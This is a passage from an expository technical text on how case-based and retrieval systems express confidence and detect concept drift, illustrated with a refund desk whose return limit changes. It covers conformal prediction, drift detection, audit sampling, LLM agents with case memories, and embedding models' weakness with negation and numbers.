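| Day 34, denied | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Day 41, denied | 7/14 = 0.50 | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Day 90, denied | 49/63 = 0.78 | 49/63 = 0.78 |
| Day 21, the query | 1/13 = 0.08 | 13/1 = 13.00 |
| **p-value** | **8/9** | **1/9** |

The request at day 21 would fit in better as an approval than every decision except the one at day 20, but as a denial it would be the strangest of the nine. With an error rate of 20%, the desk keeps "approve" and drops "deny", so the 80% prediction set is {approve}. A 90% set would contain both outcomes for every request, because with nine decisions no p-value can be below 1/9.

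The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*: every order in which the decisions could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. If the nine decisions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the strangest, so the chance that the newest one is the strangest is at most 1/9. A method that rejects an outcome only when it would make the newest decision the strangest therefore rejects the correct outcome at most 1/9 of the time.

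This argument fails once the shop cuts its limit to 14 days. The correct outcome at day 21 is now a denial, which could only have come after the eight stored decisions, so the possible orderings of these decisions are no longer equally likely.

On 11 of the 16 affected days (15 to 30), the 80% set is {approve}, which is wrong. On the other five, it contains both outcomes, mostly because those days are close to the old limit. The hit rate for the affected days is therefore 31%.

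This looks worse when compared with the desk's other two requests, day 65 and day 31. For both, the p-values are 2/9 for "approve" and 3/9 for "deny", so the 80% set contains both outcomes. Day 21 is the only request of the three for which the set contains a single outcome.

According to *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014), regions from a badly chosen nonconformity score are "useless, but they will never be misleading". However, they can be misleading when exchangeability fails, as on day 21.

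### What the guarantee leaves out

If requests were spread evenly over days 1 to 100, the desk's 80% sets would contain the correct answer on all 100 days under the old limit and on 89 of them under the new one. An auditor who looked only at the average would find the sets still met their 80% target, even though the set for a customer returning something at day 21 would not contain the correct answer.

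The same thing can happen when nothing has changed. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 irises and used conformal prediction to identify the species of one flower in each sample from its sepal length. With the nearest-neighbour score and a target of 92%, 959 of the 1,000 sets contained the correct species. But 795 of the sets listed both species, so they could not be wrong. Of the 196 that named a single species, only 164 (84%) were right. Someone who acted only on those 196 would have been wrong about 16% of the time, twice the target error rate of 8%.

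Ideally, a prediction set would have the promised hit rate for each individual query. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that this can't be guaranteed exactly without assumptions about the underlying distribution. With a continuous feature, a system will almost never have met exactly the same problem before, so its cases can't rule out an exception at that point. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), a method that met this standard for every distribution would have to return trivial sets, such as a list of all possible answers.

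A guarantee for each region is a reasonable compromise, but it needs enough cases in every region. If the desk compared requests from days 15 to 30 only with past decisions from those days, it would have just two records. No p-value could then fall below 1/3, so any set with confidence above 67% would contain both outcomes.

The average hit rate also depends on which groups the queries come from. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out that the rate falls below target if a larger share of queries comes from a group that is difficult for the system, even if the correct answers within each group stay the same.

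### Credibility and unfamiliar queries

Shafer and Vovk suggest reporting a second number, *credibility*, to guard against overconfidence when a query is unusual. Credibility is the highest p-value among the candidate answers. If it is low, the query doesn't fit well with any answer, and a prediction set with a high enough allowed error rate will be empty. In one of their samples, the flower to be identified had a longer sepal than any of the other 24. The method correctly identified it as *Iris versicolor* with 92% confidence, but only 32% credibility.

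The choice of score determines whether credibility detects an unfamiliar query. The nearest-neighbour score is a ratio, so it can stay moderate even when both distances are very large. For a request at day 400, which is 310 days from the nearest record, the desk's p-values are 3/9 for "deny" and 1/9 for "approve". The 80% set is {deny}, which happens to be right, but the desk's answer is more decisive than at day 65 even though the credibility is the same. A system that uses this score still needs a separate limit on distance.

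Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used credibility to detect images unlike a neural network's training images. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a numerical description of the image. At each layer, their program found the 75 training images whose descriptions were closest to that of the new image. The nonconformity score for a label was the number of these neighbours, over all the layers, that had a different label. To find the label's p-value, the program compared this score with the scores of several hundred labelled images it had set aside, so it did not have to recalculate everything for each new image.

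A network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters, for which it had no correct label. Credibility averaged 6%, while the network's ordinary confidence averaged 33%. For a network trained on house numbers and shown photographs of animals and objects, credibility averaged 15% and ordinary confidence 52%.

These results are encouraging, but the two scales aren't equivalent. Ordinary confidence was usually above 80% on familiar images, so 33% would stand out as well. Credibility is spread much more widely, and a fair number of familiar images get low values. The averages don't show how many familiar images a cut-off would reject in order to catch the unfamiliar ones. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked their own method by altering images so that the first layer's descriptions of them resembled those of another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and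 70% of the house numbers, although it often changed the images enough to confuse a person too.

### Hit rates after conditions change

Recent studies have measured how far hit rates fall when new problems differ from those used to set up the method. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods, four of them conformal, on seven engineering datasets. The hardest tests used problems from conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen in it. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to set up prediction sets for eight supply-chain tasks, then tested them on later months. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports on intervals for steel strength.

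| Study | Promised | Similar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawal and colleagues, conformal methods that always answer | 95% | At least 94.7% on every dataset | 48% to 75%, averaged over datasets |
| Lee | 90% | 83.6% to 99.9%, by task | 12.4% to 99.9%, by task |
| *SteelAgent* | 90% | 91.0% | 83.1% for held-out groups of steel grades, 37.6% for a held-out data source |

In the steel study, the size of the prediction sets gave little indication that the hit rate was falling. Average widths stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals while the hit rate fell from 91.0% to 37.6%.

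One of Lawal and colleagues' datasets shows how this can happen. They trained programs to predict the heating needs of buildings whose glazing area was at most 25%, then tested them on buildings with 40%. Methods based on decision trees had hit rates of 2% to 4%, because a tree gives a building with 40% glazing the same prediction as the most glazed buildings in its training data. Conformal prediction didn't help, because it widened the intervals only enough for buildings with at most 25% glazing. A program that copies its nearest case would have the same problem, because the nearest case to a building with 40% glazing is one with 25%.

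Exchangeability can fail even when conditions don't change. Lawal and colleagues used a dataset with many readings from each aircraft engine. When they calibrated the intervals on readings from engines that were also in the training data, the intervals were 10% to 30% narrower than when they set aside whole engines for calibration, and the hit rate on new engines was up to 6 percentage points lower. Case bases often hold several cases from one customer or machine, so anyone testing them should keep those cases in the same split.

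All eight of Lee's tasks went through the same disruption, but the results varied widely. The hit rate of the prediction sets for payment terms fell from 90.8% to 13.7%, while the rate for the sales office stayed at 99.9%. Standard tests detected a change in the data on every task, but how strongly they signalled it had almost no relation to how far the hit rate fell (a correlation of 0.19 at most). How heavily a model relied on its most important feature was a better predictor. In two of the three worst tasks, that feature was a document number, and few of the numbers in the training data appeared again.

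Some of the lost hits can be recovered, but the sets usually get larger. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the sets as correct answers come in, enlarging them after too many misses. In Lee's study, it raised the hit rate for one task by 72 points, but the sets then listed 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new images with labels based on the classifier's own predictions, so they don't have to wait for correct answers. This reduced the loss of hits but again made the sets larger. This method would not help the refund desk, because the desk's own label for day 21 would be "approve".

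Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new problems. When too few past cases resemble them, it in effect abstains by returning an infinitely wide interval. Lawal and colleagues found that on the five datasets where the new problems lay outside the range of the old ones, it abstained 98% of the time, which seems right.

On the other two datasets, the new problems looked familiar but their relation to the answers had changed. One involved a new type of engine fault, and the other an air-quality sensor in its first winter. The weighted method answered 63% of the engine problems and 32% of the sensor problems, with hit rates of 97% and 95%. Lawal and colleagues warn that these hit rates weren't guaranteed, because weights based on the inputs can't correct for a change in how the inputs relate to the answers. The refund desk would not get such a good result,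 because weighting past decisions by their resemblance to a request at day 21 would still favour the approval at day 20.

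## When a close match hides a changed context

Every method so far gets the return at day 21 wrong. The vote, Cheetham's indicators and the prediction sets all support "approve", because the shop approved a return at day 20 before it cut its limit from 30 days to 14. A better formula won't fix this if it uses only the information the desk already compares.

### Why no formula can separate the two requests

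Take two customers who each return goods after 21 days, one just before the shop cut its limit and one just after. The desk compares only the number of days, so both requests reach it as the number 21. Write φ(q) for the compared features of a query q, and C for the case base. Any confidence that the desk computes from these alone has the form

confidence(q) = g(φ(q), C)

where g can be any function at all. If the two queries match on the compared features and the case base hasn't changed, g has the same inputs both times and must return the same number. The correct answers differ, so the desk is wrong about one customer with exactly the confidence it has in its correct answer to the other.

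Distances, vote shares, the 1/*N* function, conformal p-values and the cosine similarity between two embeddings are all choices of g. The argument is purely logical, and it still holds with better weights on the same features or a larger collection of old cases.

At best, g is right on average. Suppose two branches share the desk, one with the old limit and one with the new, and nine in ten requests at day 21 come from the branch with the old limit. A confidence of 90% in "approve" would exactly match the share of correct answers. But "approve" would be right for every one of these requests at the old-limit branch and wrong for every one at the new-limit branch, and nobody would notice without counting the branches separately.

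Omitting a circumstance from a system's records is a problem only when that circumstance changes the right answer. A physician, for example, can ignore a patient's hair colour because it doesn't affect the treatment.

### What can still reveal the difference

The argument has conditions, and a change can become visible when one of them fails.

A compared feature may happen to change along with the rule. Suppose the shop printed new refund forms when it cut its limit, and the desk gives half its weight to the gap in days (divided by 100) and half to whether the form versions match. A day 21 request is then 0.505 away from the approval at day 20 if it is on a new form, compared with 0.005 on an old one. The desk still can't determine the right answer, but because it no longer has a close case, it can pass the request to the manager. This depends on luck, though. If the shop reprints its forms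 for another reason, the desk will raise a false alarm, and if clerks use up the old forms first, it will miss the change.

Someone can also add the missing circumstance to the case description. The date of each decision works less well than one might expect as a feature in a distance measure, because a rule can change overnight while distance in time grows slowly. On the day after the change, the latest decisions made under the old rule are only a day or two away. A note of which refund policy applied would be much better, since it differs exactly when the rule does, but somebody has to know that the policy matters and write it down.

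The last possibility is that the case base changes. Suppose the manager overrules the desk on the day 21 request, and the desk stores the denial. For a request at day 22, the three nearest records are now a denial at day 21 and approvals at days 20 and 27. The desk still approves, but the share of votes for approval falls from 100% to 67%. If the manager overrules that answer too, a request at day 23 gets a denial by 2 to 1. Two corrections turn the vote here because the new records are so close to the next query. But the desk can't make these corrections itself, so they have to come from someone who knows the right answer.

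### Four causes that look alike

A single confident mistake could have any of four causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example at the refund desk | Pattern in the errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded a feature that matters | The shop never takes back sale items, but records don't mention sales | Errors from the start, among purchases of every age | Record the feature |
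| The feature has too little weight | Records mention sales, but the weight is tiny | Errors from the start, although better cases were available | Raise the weight |
| The rule or environment changed | The limit fell from 30 days to 14 | Errors begin after a date | Retire or adjust old cases |
| A stored outcome is wrong | A clerk typed "denied" for a return at day 10 | Errors cluster around one case | Correct that case |

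If nobody ever recorded a feature, the knowledge container that holds the case vocabulary is incomplete. Schack reproduces a passage from Michael Richter saying that a system can't represent a property its attributes can't express. A changed rule is technically also an unrecorded feature, because the record doesn't include the rule in force, but the stored cases look different. If the shop has always refused sale items, the case base probably holds approvals and denials at the same ages, so the neighbours disagree and leave-one-out testing will find the weak spot. After a rule change, however, the neighbours all come from the old period and agree.

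A weight that is too low is easier to fix because the cases already record the feature. Suppose the desk's distance is 0.95 times the gap in days (divided by 100), plus 0.05 if one item was on sale and the other wasn't. A customer returns a sale item at day 10. The approved return of an ordinary item at day 8 is at a distance of 0.069, and the denied return of a sale item at day 20 is at 0.095, so the desk copies the approval. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the distances are 0.216 and 0.08, and the desk copies the denial. Because the desk compares sale status, the indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to a sale return and an ordinary return, although a weight of 0.05 can make their confidence values almost equal.

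A case can set a bad precedent even when its outcome is recorded correctly. *Case Provenance* (Leake and Whitehead, 2007) gives the example of buyers who pay an unusually high price for a house because it is near their babysitter. The recorded price is accurate, but a valuation program that keeps using this sale will overprice nearby houses.

Evaluators can often tell these causes apart from a series of wrong answers, but not from a single one. They need a log of which cases supported each answer, when the system gave it, and what the right answer turned out to be.

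### Tracking the two regularities over time

Leake and Wilson (1999) proposed using their two regularities to decide when a case base needs maintenance. When the context has changed unnoticed, problem-solution regularity falls while problem-distribution regularity stays the same, because new problems still look like old ones but the old solutions no longer fit.

According to Wilson, if problem-distribution regularity is low and still falling, the system needs more cases or better adaptation. If it is low but rising, ordinary learning is already filling the gaps, and waiting may be enough. A fall in problem-solution regularity from an acceptable level is more informative than a low level by itself, because either the problems or the environment must have changed.

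To measure problem-solution regularity, a system must check afterwards whether it retrieved the right case. Wilson describes a program called ROBBIE that, after solving a problem, searched again using the finished solution to see whether another case had a solution closer to the final one. If so, a better similarity measure would have picked that case. The method needs solutions with enough detail to compare. Wilson notes that a program that prices carrots wrongly shouldn't treat carrots as similar to a light bulb just because the bulb costs the right amount. The refund desk has the same difficulty, since half its records would match any answer.

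When solutions are numbers, the direction of the errors can also suggest a repair. CBMatrix, a program that recommends ways to organise data for large numerical problems, used old cases to predict how fast a computation would run. Those predictions would become obsolete if a scientist bought a new computer. CBMatrix collected the results that were much better or worse than predicted, and once they formed a consistent trend, it added a rule to adjust each old case when it next retrieved it. Wilson suggests that when conditions change quickly, it may be better to leave the stored cases unchanged and apply the rules at every retrieval, because the system can then withdraw a mistaken rule without repairing any cases.

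Wilson tested a similar method on tuition fees at 1,302 American colleges. With only one year of real data, Wilson simulated later years by adding inflation. The program summed its percentage errors, so that random errors would mostly cancel out while a steady bias would build up. If the total stayed above a threshold for long enough, the program fitted a straight line to the errors and used it to correct later estimates. These are the average errors from a representative trial with 2% inflation, 15 years and five queries a year:

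| Method | Queries chosen at random | Queries chosen to be similar |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18% | 18% |
| Store new cases | 17% | 13% |
| Correct for the trend | 14% | 14% |
| Both | 14% | 12% |

Storing new cases helped little with random queries because five new colleges a year rarely included a good match for the next query. The trend correction did equally well on both kinds of query because an error at any college gave information about inflation at all of them. The test favoured the trend correction, however, because the simulated inflation affected every college in much the same way. The refund desk's errors are confined to days 15 to 30, so a single correction applied to every answer could not fix them without making other answers wrong.

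### Recording where cases came from

When a mistake does come to light, other cases may contain it too. *Case provenance* is a record of where each case came from, either an outside source or the earlier case that the system adapted to produce it. Leake and Whitehead argue that early researchers saw little need for such records because they assumed that systems would promptly learn whether their solutions worked. In practice, one help desk reported an average response rate of under 8% in its annual report.

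They tested provenance on two prediction tasks, Boston house prices and the ages of abalone (a shellfish). The program began with 100 correct cases, solved each new problem by adapting the nearest case, and stored the result, deleting a random case each time to keep the total at 100. Without feedback, the average error rose with the number of adaptations separating the stored cases from a known answer.

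In one experiment, the program received the correct answer for one random case after every problem. It then either fixed only that case or also recalculated related ones. Every method of recalculating related cases reduced the error, the best methods by 12% to 17%. Recalculating the cases derived from the corrected one (its "children") worked better than recalculating the case it was derived from (its "parent"), probably because a case can have many children but only one parent.

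Choosing which case to check made a much bigger difference. When the program received the answer to the case with the longest chain of adaptations, the error was 75% lower on the abalone data and 82% lower on the housing data than when it received the answer to a random case. But this experiment, like the others, used a poor adaptation method, and Leake and Whitehead say the gains would shrink with an accurate one.

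The refund desk could use chain length to decide which of its copied denials to check first. The record at day 48 is six copies away from the decision a person made at day 90, so the desk would start there. But chain length measures how far an answer is from a verified one, and the right answers in Leake and Whitehead's work never changed. The outdated approval at day 20 has a chain length of zero because the shop made that decision itself, so a desk that relied on chain length would check it last.

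If the desk used the denial at day 21 to "correct" the approval at day 20, it would falsify a decision that was right at the time, and would do harm if the old limit still applied to old purchases. It is safer to retire the old record or mark it with the policy it belongs to.

### Detecting a change in the right answers

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between problems and their correct answers. Schack gives the examples of inflation, which gradually makes old house prices too low, and a chemical spill, which abruptly lowers prices in one area. Machine learning researchers have developed many ways to detect concept drift, but most of those that need few resources look only at the queries.

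Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, show why that is a problem by splitting the probability of a query x with correct answer y into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes the mix of queries, and P(y | x) describes the right answers to them. When only P(y | x) changes, a detector that has no access to the correct answers cannot detect the change, so the indistinguishability argument also applies to a whole stream of queries. If the refund desk receives the same spread of purchase ages before and after the change, it also gives the same spread of answers with the same confidence. Watching the outputs for a shift, which *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes as a substitute for correct answers, would therefore not help.

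Such detectors can still work if the two parts change together, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) reports that they depend on the assumption that this happens often. At the shop, customers who read about the new limit might stop bringing goods back after three weeks, which would shift the mix of ages. But a detector that tracks the mix would also react to the rush after Christmas, when the right answers haven't changed.

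Checking answers against outcomes avoids this problem, but a rising error rate can also mislead. Suppose a desk makes mistakes on 2% of the requests it should approve and 20% of those it should deny. If 10% of requests deserve a denial, its overall error rate is 3.8%. If that share rises to 50%, the error rate rises to 11%, although the desk is no worse at either kind of request. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) recommends tracking the two rates separately. In the paper's tests, a detector that did this raised no excess false alarms when only the mix of outcomes changed, unlike detectors that used the overall error rate.

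Measuring a separate error rate for each outcome requires enough examples of each. Prati and de Faria keep a running count that multiplies old results by a factor such as 0.9 at each step, which gives it a memory of roughly ten answers. If none of the recent requests deserved a denial, the error rate for denials is zero divided by zero. Some software reports this as 0% or 100%, which can look like a sudden change, so Prati and de Faria report no value instead.

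### Comparing old and new cases through coverage

Lu, Zhang and Lu (2010), in *Detecting Change via Competence Model*, detect drift with the coverage sets that Smyth and his colleagues developed for deleting cases. The method needs a batch of new cases with known outcomes, and works as follows:

1. Merge the new cases with the old ones, and find each case's related set (the cases it can solve and those that can solve it).
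2. Give every case in a sample equal weight, and divide that weight equally among the related sets it belongs to.
3. To compare two samples, find the collection of related sets where their total weights differ most, and double the difference. The result runs from 0 to 2.
4. Draw many pairs of random samples from the old case base, and note the largest distance between any pair.
5. Report a change if the new cases are further than this from the old ones.

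If the manager has denied returns at days 16, 21 and 25 under the new limit, the 8-day rule relates these denials only to each other, because it requires matching outcomes. They share no related sets with the old records, so the distance is 2, the maximum. If the desk counted any two requests within 8 days as solving each other, the denials would be grouped with the approvals around them. The method can therefore detect a change in the right answers only if its definition of "solves" takes outcomes into account.

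It also shows where the change is. In Lu and colleagues' example, cases record whether milk is still good after a given number of hours out of the fridge. When conditions change so that milk lasts longer, a cup that is still good at 15 hours stands out among spoiled ones.

They tested the method on artificial data. In STAGGER, the correct category of an object depends on its size, colour and shape, and the rule switches suddenly. In CIRCLES, points inside a circle are positive, and the circle moves and grows. Both tests change the right answers but not the mix of queries. MIXED keeps the rule for classifying a point but changes how often different values occur.

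| Test | New cases in the batch | Missed changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 100 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| MIXED | 500 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| MIXED | 100 | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| CIRCLES, sudden | 200 | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| CIRCLES, sudden | 100 | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| CIRCLES, gradual | 100 | 77.3%, falling to 38.4% | 9% to 11% |

Lu and colleagues used 100 random comparisons to set the threshold for the STAGGER and MIXED results here, but only ten for CIRCLES. More comparisons tend to raise the largest distance found, which reduces false alarms but lets more real changes go undetected.

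The STAGGER result shows that the method can detect a change that is invisible in the queries, but a sudden switch between simple rules is about the easiest version of the problem. In the gradual test, where the circle's new position replaced the old one over 300 cases, the method missed 38% of changes in the batch after the replacement was complete. Lu and colleagues had kept the earlier batches, which mixed both rules, in the case base, so the new cases stood out less from the old ones.

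The method also has to keep every case in memory, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of cases, according to *An online competence-based concept drift detection algorithm* (2016). Most organisations, though, will probably find it harder to get 100 or more recent correct answers.

Spam filters are in a better position because many users correct the filter's mistakes as they read their email. But these filters also face what Schack calls *adversarial drift*, in which someone deliberately changes the problems to make the system fail. In 2005, Delany, Cunningham and two colleagues dealt with this by adding new emails to a filter's case base and periodically reselecting its features. New features are needed because spammers invent new wording, and a filter that compares only last year's words can't detect it, however many recent emails it stores.

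The methods in this table differ mainly in whether they use correct answers. The last column assumes that the correct answers change while the mix of queries stays the same.

| Method | Needs recent correct answers | Can notice the change |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest case | No | No |
| Vote share or size of the prediction set | No | No |
| Comparing batches of queries | No | No |
| Problem-solution regularity over time | Yes | Yes |
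| Error rate for each outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues' comparison of cases | Yes | Yes |
| Case provenance | Only to spread a correction | Not by itself |

### How many answers to check

A system that can't afford hundreds of correct answers can still check a few. Suppose a person normally finds that 5% of the system's answers are wrong. If the person checks five randomly chosen answers and the errors are independent, the probability of finding at least three wrong is

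10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%. If something has changed and half the answers are now wrong, the probability is 50%. Three errors in five are therefore strong evidence of a change, but finding fewer than three is weak evidence that all is well, because this audit misses even a 50% error rate half the time.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms at a 5% error rate | Alarms at a 50% error rate |
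|---|---|---|
| At least 3 errors in 5 answers | 0.1% | 50% |
| At least 2 errors in 5 answers | 2.3% | 81% |
| At least 3 errors in 10 answers | 1.2% | 95% |

Lowering the alarm threshold from three errors to two makes false alarms much more likely over repeated audits. With one audit a week and no change in the error rate, the two-error rule has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 6% for the three-error rule. If the error rate rises to 50%, the three-error rule takes two weeks on average to raise the alarm.

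How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common such changes are. If half the answers are wrong in one week out of 100, and 5% are wrong in the other weeks, about 81% of the three-error rule's alarms will be real.

Which answers the auditor checks can matter more than the exact rule for raising an alarm. After the refund limit falls to 14 days, the desk is wrong only for days 15 to 30, or 16% of requests if they are spread evenly over days 1 to 100. Five random answers would contain the three or more errors needed for an alarm only about 3% of the time. But the desk approves everything up to day 30, so 16 of every 30 approvals are wrong. Checking five random approvals instead raises the chance of an alarm to 56%.

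An auditor can't know in advance which answers a change will affect, so it makes sense to spread the checks across approvals and denials, and across different kinds of request. Some checks must cover high-confidence answers, such as the desk's approvals at day 21.

### When the right answers arrive late or not at all

Outcomes that are reported without an audit take less work to collect, but they are rarely a fair sample. Prati and de Faria give the example of lending, where a bank finds out whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have. The refund desk has the opposite problem, because a customer it wrongly refuses will probably complain, while one it wrongly pays has no reason to. After the limit falls, all of the desk's new mistakes are wrongful payments, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that its decisions are still right.

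Delay causes trouble even if every outcome eventually arrives. Prati and de Faria note that a bank may take weeks to confirm a fraudulent payment, and Leake and Whitehead note that faults in a product design may take months or years to appear. *DT-GOL* (2026) illustrates the effect with a stream in which correct answers arrive 500 steps late and the rule that determines them changes at step 5,000. Every answer that arrives before step 5,500 still follows the old rule. Until then, any detector that relies on these outcomes will report no problem, and a system that learns from them will keep learning the old rule.

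Paying someone to check recent answers can shorten the wait when the right answer can be known immediately. The shop's manager, for example, could rule on a return in a minute. Nobody can judge a loan or a new product that quickly, so a system in those areas has to rely more on other warnings, such as news of a change in the law or the economy.

Another option is to estimate the missing outcomes. Prati and de Faria use the model's probabilities to count each unresolved answer until the real outcome arrives. In some of their real settings, this gave an accurate estimate of recall, the share of cases in a class that the model identifies correctly, but it only partly corrected the other measures. The method's bias depends on how well the model's probabilities match reality, and a hidden change disrupts that match. The refund desk's approvals at day 21 have full confidence, so this method would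 count each of them as correct until the manager ruled on it.

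## How language models misuse close matches

Suppose the shop replaces the refund desk's vote with a language model. The model receives each new request as text, along with the three most similar past decisions and perhaps the refund policy. This could correct the wrong decision on the day-21 return. A score computed only from the number of days can't distinguish a request made before the rule change from one made after it, but a language model can use the whole record. If the records include dates and the prompt includes the new 14-day limit, the model has enough information to deny the return.

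Whether it does so depends on retrieval and reuse, which now work differently. Retrieval usually compares text embeddings, so nobody has decided which features count or how much. Reuse follows no fixed rule either. The desk always copies the majority, but a language model may copy an old decision, adapt it, or use it as a contrast and decide the opposite way.

### Two agents with case memories

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, describe an agent that answers research questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. Each of its cases holds a task, the plan the agent followed, and whether it succeeded. The agent works as follows:

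1. The program computes an embedding of the new task and retrieves the stored tasks with the highest cosine similarity, usually four, including failures.
2. A language model called the planner reads these cases along with the new task and breaks the task into subtasks.
3. Another model, the executor, carries out each subtask with tools such as a search engine.
4. The planner checks the results and makes a new plan if the task is unfinished.
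5. At the end, the program stores the task, the final plan and the outcome as a new case.

The program sets no similarity threshold, so it takes the top four cases however dissimilar they are.

In another version, a small neural network replaces cosine similarity. It learns from past outcomes to estimate the probability that a case is a good guide to a task, and the program retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. This is closer to what a case-based system needs, because a case that looks relevant but keeps leading to failure will drop down the ranking. But the network learns from whether the agent solved the task, not from whether the case helped, so it overrates cases that are usually retrieved for easy tasks.

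Zhou and colleagues found that the cases helped when they tested the agent on seven sets of factual questions, using another model to judge how well its answers matched the correct ones. The average score was 72.2 without cases, 77.9 with one case and 78.5 with four, and it fell slightly with more than four. Cases from four of the question sets also raised scores on the other three, by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The evidence that the agent keeps learning from its cases is weaker. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the learned retrieval, but it also rose from 78.7% to 84.5% with the case memory switched off.

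Stocker's data-science agent is stricter about what it retrieves and what it keeps. It writes a hypothesis about how to improve its competition entry, uses that as a query, and accepts only cases above a similarity threshold. It adds summaries of those cases to the hypothesis and reads their full code when it writes its own. The program stores the result only if the code ran without errors, beat the best score so far, and isn't a near-duplicate of an equal or better solution. If the code crashed or gave no score, the program adds the attempt to a separate list of failed approaches, which serves as a warning to the agent.

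Each case also has a reuse rate, which the agent sees when it retrieves the case. The program counts a case as reused when the case was in the agent's prompt and the agent then wrote a similar enough solution that passed the filter. A high rate is evidence that the agent borrows from a case, but only weak evidence that the case improves its work. Stocker tested the agent on two competitions, with four runs each. The case base raised accuracy from 0.810 to 0.815 on one, but the agent made a larger gain without it on the other, so the test is too small to show whether the case base helps.

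Neither agent checks whether circumstances have changed since it stored a case. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that most memory methods for interactive agents pass along the selected experience without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold.

### What text embeddings miss

A single word can reverse the right answer, so a retrieval method should be sensitive to such changes. *NevIR* (2023) tests this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a method passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ordering passes 25% of the time, but a method that ignores the negation always fails because it ranks the same document first for both queries.

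*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and found that the results depended heavily on whether the model read the query and the document together.

| How the method works | Pairs it ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Computes separate embeddings of the query and the document | 6.5% to 39.0% |
| Reads the query and one document together and scores the match | 24.9% to 65.2% |
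| A language model reads the query and both documents and ranks them | 11.4% to 77.3% |

Of the 16 embedding models, 15 scored below chance. People get every pair right, according to the original study.

Training on similar pairs raised one embedding model's score from 11.1% to 50.1%, but badly damaged its ordinary search results. Van den Elsen and colleagues avoided much of the damage by stopping the training at a better point, which still gave 48.9%. Other researchers disagree about how much general performance has to suffer. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports a loss, as its title states, while *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large improvements on negation with comparable performance on general tests.

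Texts with opposite meanings can get high similarity scores. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" using three embedding models, and got similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but negating the sentence gave 0.98.

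Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it. Frias attributes this to how people edit instructions: they usually reverse one by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's examples, word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rate the reversal as the closer match.

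Embeddings may still contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original, the two best models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The test was small, with ten pairs of each kind and one author, but it suggests that better models can detect a reversal when word overlap is equal. In ordinary text, differences in word overlap usually obscure the reversal.

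Numbers cause similar trouble. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test left out dates because they are more complex to compare.

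*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested how embedding models compare measurements, including lengths of time. In both of the models it examined most closely, "2.5 seconds" was more similar to "7.5 seconds" than to "3 seconds", apparently because the digits look alike. Across 24 models and four kinds of measurement, the similarities put pairs in the right order 68% of the time on average. Training a separate formula for each model to pick out whatever information about size its embeddings contained raised that average by only about 1.5 percentage points.

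A refund desk that compared requests by embedding therefore couldn't rely on day 21 being placed closer to day 20 than to day 41. Writing the date of each decision into its record might not help retrieval much either. According to *TEMPS* (2026), embedding-based search matches topics well but times poorly. With a separate component for time, the paper's own method ranked the right document first for 25.4% of queries on one test, up from 19.9% for the best earlier method.

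Disagreement among neighbours is a useful warning, but a search can miss the records that disagree. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) adds negated copies of documents to six collections and measures what share of the relevant facts appears in the top 20 results. With a recent embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, that share fell by 7 to 25 percentage points. Some of the fall was inevitable because more facts had to fit into the same 20 places. An ordinary keyword search did about as badly.

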